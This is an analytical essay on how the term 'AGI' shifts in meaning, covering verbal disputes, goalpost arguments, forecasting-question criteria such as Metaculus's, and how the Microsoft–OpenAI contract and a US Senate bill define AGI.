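The name "motte and bailey" comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). In a medieval castle of this kind, the bailey was pleasant land behind a ditch, and the motte was a mound with a dank stone tower. The defenders preferred the bailey but withdrew to the motte when hard pressed. Shackel compares the bailey to claims that someone wants to make but can't easily defend, and the motte to duller claims that are easy to defend. The speaker falls back on the duller claims when challenged and returns to the original ones once the critics leave.

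The simplest case is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous statement with one exciting but false meaning and one trivial but true meaning. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong, but it may mean only that people get their moral beliefs from society. "AGI is here" could work similarly. The exciting claim would be that machines can now do what people can, and the safe claim would be that they can do many kinds of task.

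In a later post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Shackel explained that a motte and bailey is a body of claims, not itself a fallacy. It often involves no equivocation, since a speaker can retreat from one claim to another without using any word in two senses. A speaker commits a fallacy by offering arguments for the safe claims as if they supported the bold ones. When different people defend different parts of the same doctrine, a critic can object to the doctrine but can't fairly accuse any one of them of a fallacy because of what the others said.

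Altman made a retreat of this kind in a Forbes profile. He said "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and explained a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", as Gizmodo recounts. He also conceded that reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). The second position is much safer because a spiritual statement is hard to test. But a single retreat may be an honest correction, and Shackel's pattern also requires a return to the bold claim.

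Brockman came closer to the full pattern at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he talked of an AGI era, then called AGI a "spiritual" concept, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". A defender could still say that he was speaking loosely about an era throughout and never retreated from anything.

### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

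In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about a word. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

He borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so separating the two meanings resolves the dispute.

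People often can't give a neat definition of their own words, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need one:

1. Ban the disputed word, and any synonyms that could sneak it back in.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would help to settle the original question.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

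Many disputes are partly verbal, and the test of banning the disputed word separates the part about the word from the rest. Banning "planet" may well end an argument about Pluto, but banning "murderer" won't end an argument about whether someone is a murderer if people also disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that nobody can state the issue without them. AGI is not one of these, because people can describe tasks and machines without it.

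When two people offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own numbered term. The strong sense of AGI could be AGI₁, the human-level sense AGI₂ and the weak sense AGI₃. The two people then say what they believe about each.

A dispute over whether AGI is impossible can be verbal for one pair of people and factual for another. LeCun and Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, but both think that AGI₁ is impossible and AGI₂ is possible. Their dispute was verbal on those points, though they still disagree about how much a human brain could learn. The dispute between Landgrebe and Smith and their critic Rapaport would continue even if they all stopped using the term "AGI". Landgrebe and Smith would still say that no computer will ever match human intelligence, and Rapaport would still find their argument inadequate. As Chalmers points out,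 whether a disagreement over a sentence is verbal or factual depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about.

The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is also partly verbal. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, answers no, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said yes in 2023. Yet Todd calls current AI "impressively general", and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of their time had serious faults. All three accept that AGI₃ exists. The remaining questions are about AGI₂, and people can ask each of them without using the term "AGI".

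### What is left to dispute?

One question is whether models can learn on the job. Todd wrote before Astra's release that they couldn't learn from experience over more than about a week, because of limits on how much information they could consider at once. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also said in 2026 that models still couldn't learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

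"Learn" may be ambiguous too. A model that picks up a task from a few examples in a prompt has learned it in one sense, but it may have to start again in the next conversation. Chalmers advises banning the second word as well in such cases. The parties can instead ask whether a model that has worked at a company for six months does the job better than it did on its first day.

It is also unclear how reliable a system must be to count as AGI. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, Hassabis said that AGI would have to be "much more consistent across the board" than systems were then. He suggested that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find a hole in it, VentureBeat reported. If a "hole" means any gap in ability, this test is stricter than the human-level sense requires, since experts could find a gap in most people within an hour. The test is more reasonable if a "hole"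 means an unexpected failure at something the system usually does well.

Some disagreements about physical skill are factual and others are verbal. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and tell jokes but also "grease a car". A later proposal, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. People who disagree about whether a particular robot can do this have a factual dispute, which they can settle by testing the robot in a kitchen. If they agree that a system can't do it but disagree about whether it still counts as AGI, their dispute is about what the term means.

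The share of jobs that a system must be able to do can also be unclear. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to work largely by itself and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and says that this is clearly not so. "Most" could also mean just over half, a much lower bar. People can avoid this ambiguity by estimating the percentage of jobs, or of paid working hours, for which an employer would choose the machine.

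They may still care about the word after agreeing on all these facts. Chalmers says word meanings matter when a contract or a law depends on them, or when a word has strong associations, as "torture" does. AGI has strong associations too. Todd calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that AGI already exists, because listeners may wonder why it was supposed to be such a big deal and stop expecting larger changes. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, which would give a company a reason to say it has arrived whether or not anyone agrees on what it is.

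### Does growing disagreement show that the idea was empty?

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a vague destination, the Bay Area. Someone driving there from Chicago can head west without deciding whether the Bay Area includes Santa Cruz. The passengers may not argue about that until they are nearly there, and the argument doesn't mean that they had no destination when they left.

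Toner gives a similar history of the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI systems could each do one thing, such as filter spam or recognise zip codes. All the ideas were far off then, and the term was useful for pointing in their general direction. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so Toner thinks the term is now more misleading than helpful.

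She also explains why the differences between definitions didn't seem to matter much. If AI had improved evenly, from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, it might have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities are "jagged", far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. So part of the growing disagreement comes from how AI has developed, and people could not have avoided that part by defining the word more carefully at the start.

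Other researchers think the idea was confused from the beginning. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, for example, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

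Gopnik's argument is a good reason to doubt that general intelligence is a single ability that a person or machine can have more of, but it doesn't show that the human-level sense is incoherent. We can still ask whether a machine can do the tasks that people do, even if it needs many different abilities to do them, just as a general education can cover many subjects.

Irving's comparison shows that an idea can be sound and still cause more disagreement as people get closer to it, but it doesn't show that AGI is such an idea. The towns of the Bay Area are close together, so a driver who picks the wrong one hasn't gone far out of the way. But if one passenger wanted San Francisco and another wanted Seattle, they could also agree to drive west from Chicago for a while, even though they meant different places by "the west coast". In Toner's example, the people who use AGI to mean o3 with tools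 and those who use it to mean AI that could run civilisation seem more like these two passengers. The comparison works better for people who all use the human-level sense and differ only about how many tasks are enough.

More disagreement also doesn't prove that AGI is near. People argue more about the details of a trip when they think it is about to happen, but they can be wrong about how soon it will happen.

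AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* also objects that if AGI is such a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when someone has built it. This is a strong point against expecting a single dramatic arrival, but a change can be enormous without having an exact date. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, and nobody concludes that it didn't matter. The essay's larger claim is that reaching AGI would not suddenly change AI's effects on the world. Todd, by contrast, thinks that AI able to do almost everything people do could cause explosive economic growth, and this disagreement would remain even if both sides stopped using the word "AGI".

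### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Many people who think AGI has arrived complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Deni Ellis Béchard makes this argument in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Chess was once seen as a sign of thinking, but it became less important to the debate after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Turing test had been the main benchmark since 1950, but when GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, the result got little news coverage. A friend of Béchard's says most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, and perhaps superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect humanity's special status by dismissing an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it.

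Similarly, Vinyals said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. This is better evidence of a raised standard than most, because he is comparing his own judgments at two times. A field can seem to raise its standard even when no individual has, because the people who thought winning at chess was enough may stop talking about it after a machine wins, while those who always wanted more keep talking.

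The usual reply is that a machine's success on a test can show that the test was poor. Chess seemed to be good evidence of intelligence because people who play it well can usually do many other things. Deep Blue then showed that a machine could play it superbly and do nothing else. People looking for broad ability had good reason to drop chess as a test, and they could do so without changing what they were looking for. Chess was never much of a test for AGI anyway, since the term caught on partly as a reaction to Deep Blue. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point to Scientific American about the bar exam, which a machine may do well on by repeating material from its training.

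An earlier remark by Vinyals supports this reply. In The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift*, he imagined getting a current model from a secret lab five or ten years earlier and concluding that AGI had arrived or was very close. He then said that "the closer you are, the more you find", and gave hallucinations as an example. His younger self would have judged the model before finding the faults that appear with longer use. Finding them later could change his verdict on the model without raising his standard for AGI.

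This reply is too easy if sceptics can use it every time. Calling the test poor is a good answer when they can say what it failed to measure and why that matters, as with chess. It is much weaker if their only reason is that a machine passed, or if most people would fail the replacement test. Sceptics can guard against the charge by saying in advance what would change their minds, as Marcus did when he agreed on ten tasks with Brundage.

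The standard has also moved in the other direction. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean performing cognitive tasks, and then doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Musser similarly observes that researchers used to redraw the line to keep machines and humans apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to remove it. A company that says its model has reached AGI after leaving out the car and coffee tasks has also changed the standard, unless it can explain why those tasks should never have counted.

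## How the choice of sense changes forecasts

People who forecast AGI often name a year without saying what would have to happen by then. A forecasting website has to specify this to judge forecasts afterwards, so it publishes written conditions, called resolution criteria, with each question. Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. On 26 October 2026, its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030.

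### What do the two questions require?

Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. Matthew Barnett wrote a harder version that August, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, has a copy of Barnett's question under the same title, with the full criteria.

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
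|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each field |
| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, counting only one answer to each |
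| Action | Learn the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

The Loebner Prize was a competition for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The cello didn't fit in the car because it was too big." The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The system must have had fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1980s Atari game that was long difficult for AI systems because a player must take many actions before scoring any points.

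Both questions also require a single unified system rather than a bundle of separate programs, one for each task. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question and describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the car.

Neither question uses AGI in the strong sense, since people can do everything on both lists. But the "weakly general" question requires more than the weak sense does. A model that can translate, write software and give legal advice handles many kinds of task, but it would still fail if it couldn't learn the game. In notes on AI timelines, Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a well-educated teenager, but noted that Metaculus had stronger criteria for weak AGI.

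Barnett's question is closer to the human-level sense, especially because it includes physical work. But it tests only four abilities, so it is a good test of that sense only if a system with those four would have most of the others. That is a reasonable guess about a person, but a company could train one network on just the listed tasks and get a system that did little else, and the rule about a unified system wouldn't exclude it.

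### How far apart are the dates?

The table gives the median forecast for each question at several times. The median is the date by which the forecasters, taken together, think the event has a 50% chance of happening.

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| September–October 2025 | April 2027 | October 2033 |
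| Early November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Whether forecasters now expect AGI sooner depends on which column one reads. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the "weakly general" date moved two months earlier and the "general" date moved about two years and seven months earlier. Measured from the beginning of 2025, the "weakly general" date moved nine months later, although AI improved enormously in that time. The "general" date moved to 2033 after February 2025, but by Metaculus' December figure it was 15 April 2030, only eleven days later than in February.

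Both medians are very uncertain. In October 2026, the middle half of the "weakly general" forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, and the middle half of the "general" forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The September 2026 date had already passed. Some people may not have updated old predictions, and others may have thought an existing system would later turn out to qualify.

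A third Metaculus question covers the time from "(weak) AGI" to superintelligent AI. The median forecast in October was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" system. Adding medians is only a rough method, and far fewer people answered the third question. But the result makes some sense if forecasters think that software could become superintelligent before a robot can put together a model car. The criteria allow that order, even though the names suggest that AI will be weakly general, then general, then superintelligent.

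### Why is the "weakly general" question still open?

The question was still open in late October 2026, weeks after Brockman and Huang had announced that AGI had arrived. That February, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, had counted three of the four tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

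Those are three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. This may not be a serious obstacle, since newer models can usually do what older ones could. The rule about training data is a bigger problem, because companies train language models on internet text, where old exam papers are easy to find, and rarely publish a full list of what they used. A model could solve research problems in mathematics and still fail to qualify because nobody can show that it was trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.

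The game is a different kind of obstacle, because a company gains little from having a general-purpose model explore all 24 rooms under the stated conditions. A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), is about when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes. In November 2025, its 62 forecasters expected this to happen by the end of April 2026, a year and a half before the "weakly general" median at the time. They evidently didn't expect learning the game to take the longest, though a program built only for the game might be enough for their question.

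*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that conversation may be the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which someone is actively trying to make the machine fail. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the criterion as requiring judges who know roughly what they are doing, and GPT-4.5's success in 2025 may not meet that standard. A well-informed judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and see whether the reply was a polite refusal with a lecture about safety. Companies train their models to respond that way, so a model could fail because of this training even if it had every ability the question is meant to measure.

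Because of these obstacles, the fact that the question remains open is poor evidence that current systems lack general ability. Nobody has shown one system meeting every condition, but that could be because current systems can't do it or because nobody has tried. People who bet on the question need to consider both possibilities. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the rule about a unified system, not because of a general view about how capable AI would be. When that market was created, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025.

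### Could the "general" question be too easy?

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that settles Barnett's question will deserve to be called AGI. ("Strong" here only distinguishes Barnett's question from the "weakly general" one.) In April 2026, the market gave a 76% chance that it would be absurd to call that system AGI. Very little play money was at stake, and the market's creator will decide the answer, so the percentage doesn't mean much. The complaint behind the market is that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities might pass all four tests and still have some basic limitation that stopped it from running a company or developing a medicine.

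The tests are also short, and even the conversation lasts only two hours, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most office workers.

The question's requirements could also turn out to be too strict. A system that did all the world's desk work would change the economy, but the question would stay open if the system couldn't control a robot. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks AGI should include manual work.

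Barnett's question can resolve without an independent test, through a public demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a vote by Barnett and two AI experts. A company would have to say that its system can build the car and pass the other tests, not just that it is AGI. Forecasters also have to predict what companies will say and how Barnett and the experts will vote. Some forecasters may not have read the criteria and may answer according to their own idea of AGI, but their forecasts count toward the same median.

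### A headline with the wrong date

Suppose a newspaper had reported on 26 October 2026 that "forecasters expect AGI next September". The date would be accurate, since the "weakly general" median was 3 September 2027. But suppose its readers took "AGI" to mean a machine that could also do practical physical work and hold its own against determined judges. The forecast for something like that was the "general" one:

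- **Date in the headline:** 3 September 2027
- **Date for the system the readers had in mind:** 8 November 2030
- **Error:** 3 years, 2 months and 5 days, or about 3.2 years

The readers would think they had about ten months to prepare from the day of the report, when the forecasters gave them about four years. If they took AGI to mean a machine that could do nearly all human work, even the later date might be too early, and the answers to the two questions don't show by how much.

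Metaculus has made this mistake easy. In January 2025, the web address of its "weakly general" question still contained the words "first artificial general intelligence system", and an earlier version of the question used "an artificial general intelligence" in place of the current "AI system". A reporter who copied the date and the words in the address would have misled readers despite quoting the site accurately.

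### Why did researchers expect tasks to fall before jobs?

Wording can change a forecast by much more than three years. AI Impacts, a research group, has run several surveys of people who publish at AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the group's 2023 survey, which included two questions about machines outperforming people at everything.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another question, which 774 participants answered, was about "full automation of labor", when unaided machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for that was 69 years later, in 2116.

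The gap between the two dates is very hard to explain if we take them literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining risks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, there would seem to be nothing left of the job. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because participants had instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also had instructions to ignore any part of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror.

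The way the survey asked its questions may explain some of the difference. Before the question about all occupations, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about a surgeon's day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. People may also picture tasks as short and self-contained, like questions on a test, and a job as more than a list of tasks.

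The same thing happened in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 participants, about a fifth of those invited, put the full automation of labour 122 years away, at about 2138, much later than their date for every task. The date for all occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, so these distant dates are unstable even when the wording stays the same. All three surveys are now out of date as forecasts, but they are still good evidence of how much an answer can depend on the question.

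*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey, from 2019, in which HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts used the same abbreviation for "high-level machine intelligence", which has a different definition. The 2019 version requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Impacts version requires them to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart that plotted both sets of answers as "HLMI" would compare forecasts of different events.

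### Forecasting without the word

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids much of this by giving names to particular abilities and forecasting each one separately. The main ones are:

- **Automated Coder:** AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
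- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is well above AGI in the human-level sense if the standard is one ordinary adult, since no adult matches the top experts in every field. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the label "AGI" in its charts but says in the text that it means TED-AI.

The definitions of the coder and the researcher depend on what a company would choose. This has the advantage of setting a standard of usefulness without a list of tests, but nobody can observe the milestone directly unless a company actually makes the choice. One can still ask people about easier versions of the choice. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, cites a survey in which OpenAI's researchers said how many colleagues they would give up to keep using the best current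 models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount. This differs from the comparison in the definition of SAR, but the number could rise over time towards 100%.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028, and Eli Lifland expected one in mid-2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the more demanding SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The forecasts changed mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that most of the acceleration came from AI.

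Because the definitions are written down, a reader can tell that Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their minds about the evidence and didn't just make the milestone easier to reach. Readers could not tell these apart in Altman's changing statements about whether OpenAI had built AGI. But the group does sometimes replace a milestone. *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, used a "superhuman coder", which Lifland describes as somewhat more capable than the Automated Coder, so any comparison with the 2026 forecasts has to allow for the difference.

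Separate milestones also let critics say which step they doubt. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings provide evidence about automating AI research, and therefore about SAR, but little about how soon TED-AI would follow. An AI excellent at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that takes a long time to collect. Lifland and colleagues expect TED-AI to follow much sooner, partly because the automated researchers would help to build the next system. A single forecast for "AGI" would have hidden this disagreement about how AI will develop.

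People who repeat these forecasts don't always keep the new names. Tadepalli gives the definition of TED-AI and the 35–65% range correctly, then sums them up as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". This replaces TED-AI with superintelligence, which the group forecasts separately, and turns a range that includes odds below even into a prediction. The summary could mislead someone who saw it without the rest of the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "superintelligence" more broadly still, for AI that can automate AI research or do all digital tasks. He also lists other things people may mean by "timelines", including the time until AI affects the physical world, until humans can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

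A forecaster can use "AGI" in a title and still say exactly what they are predicting. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first defines what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" more precisely, then puts the chance of it by early 2027 at about 6%. Readers who disagree can say whether they dispute the definition or the percentage.

A precise milestone can still be very hard to date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, about whether progress on longer programming tasks would keep accelerating, moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift, with no change of definition, is far larger than the 3.2 years between Metaculus's two questions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project started to rely more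 on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because people disagreed so much about the acceleration assumption.

People can also quote a date without its conditions. The AI Futures Project decided in the same update that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing down. The year in a title may not be a median either. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the chance of AGI arriving by the end of that year can still be below 50%.

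## What the shifts do to contracts, laws and arguments about risk

From 2019 to April 2026, a contract worth billions of dollars between Microsoft and OpenAI included a clause that depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and provided its computing power, and in return it could sell OpenAI's technology until OpenAI built AGI. The companies rewrote the clause twice and then dropped it.

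### The Charter and the 2019 contract

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft may have thought it was giving up little by accepting a license that excluded AGI. In emails that GeekWire quotes, the head of Microsoft's AI research told colleagues he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI".

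The contract became public in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI almost as the Charter does, but refers to "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". A thousand specialised programs that together outperformed people at most paid work would arguably satisfy the Charter, but no single one of them would satisfy the contract.

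Both versions are close to the human-level sense of AGI, but a system has to outperform people, and only economically valuable work counts. That includes laying bricks but not following the plot of a film.

The Decoder reported that the 2019 clause let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access to the company's technology by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI. The decision therefore belonged to the side that stood to gain from it, and the definition left much to the board's judgment. For example, if desk jobs made up 45% of all working hours but 60% of all pay, a system that outperformed people at every desk job and nothing else would do "most" work measured by pay, but not by hours.

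The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Companies used to pay people to do arithmetic all day, but hardly any do now because computers do it so cheaply. A system that took over most of today's paid work might make that work nearly worthless, and most of the remaining valuable work would then be work the system couldn't do. The definition doesn't specify whether to value work at prices from before or after the system arrived.

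Another promise in OpenAI's Charter depends on the same word. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Some forecasters now think that AI able to match top experts at virtually all mental work could arrive that soon, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and has the right values. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in 2026 emphasize AGI less than the Charter did.

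### What was the $100 billion test?

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and the two companies added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to their contract. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. At the time, The Decoder put Microsoft's share of those profits at $92 billion. Willison quotes a report by The Information that the total for OpenAI's earliest backers was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

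The AI only had to be capable of generating $100 billion in profit, a detail that the common summary "AGI means $100 billion in profit" leaves out. Microsoft also had to approve the method for assessing that capability, so OpenAI's board could no longer decide entirely by itself whether AGI had been reached.

Even with an agreed method, the test would have been hard to apply, because how much a system could earn depends on its running costs, its competitors and the number of years counted. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Its accounts would therefore have been little help in estimating those earnings.

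Profit is also a poor sign of AGI in any sense. Apple makes about $100 billion a year, mostly by selling phones. A program that designed new medicines and did nothing else might earn as much over several years. A machine that could do every human job might earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones.

The contract also prohibited Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites. If the same definition of AGI applied to this ban, a low bar for AGI would have freed OpenAI from its obligations sooner, but it would also have extended the ban to more systems.

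By mid-2025, the companies openly disagreed about the clause. OODA Loop reported that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. According to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to become a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

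Each company's opinion about AGI matched its financial interest. Both may have been sincere, but a vague definition made it easy for them to believe what suited them.

### Would a panel of experts have helped?

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft reached a new agreement that requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built AGI. The agreement also reduced the consequences of such a finding (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Once the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. Microsoft can also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

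| Terms | Test for AGI | Who would decide | What a finding of AGI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | End Microsoft's access |
| 2023 | Adds the ability to generate investors' maximum profits | OpenAI's board, using a method Microsoft approved | End Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | Not stated in the announcement | OpenAI, then an expert panel | End the revenue share, exclusivity and access to research |
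| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

A lot of money still depended on the panel. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue, which The Decoder put at 20%, until the panel agreed that OpenAI had AGI.

A panel is a good way to deal with a conflict of interest, but it can't make a vague definition precise. The announcement named no panel members and described no tests. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, so the experts would presumably have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. They might have disagreed about whether a model was AGI even if they agreed about everything it could do.

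In April 2026, the companies gave up on the idea. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls this phrase an apparent reference to the AGI clause, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

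An accountant can apply the new terms, because they consist of dates, a percentage and a maximum. Under these terms, talking about AGI also has fewer contractual consequences. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, his words had no effect on the payments. Six months earlier, people could have asked whether the same remark was a declaration for the panel to verify.

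### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, relied on the term AGI differently. In the complaint, published by HackerNoon, his lawyers say that OpenAI was supposed to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, but began locking down its technology for private gain after "having reached the threshold of AGI". Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They quote Microsoft scientists who wrote that it could be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

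The sense of AGI changes between the evidence and the conclusion. The scientists were impressed by how many kinds of task GPT-4 could handle, which is evidence for AGI in the weak sense. They also described GPT-4 as incomplete. The Charter's threshold is much higher, and GPT-4 could not have replaced most workers.

Without the term "AGI", Musk's lawyers would be arguing that GPT-4 can do many kinds of task, so it outperforms people at most paid work. That argument is unconvincing. Musk could still claim that OpenAI broke its promises, but he would need evidence about what it promised and what it did, rather than about whether GPT-4 should be called AGI.

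### Do any laws define AGI?

In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* in the US Senate to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior officials at the Department of Defense. The bill defines AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains.

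This is the human-level sense, limited to mental work. But "the potential to" makes the test much weaker. An engineer might say that a half-trained model has the potential to match people, or that today's models could match people with better tools and memory. The bill also doesn't specify whether "human intelligence" is that of an ordinary adult or an expert.

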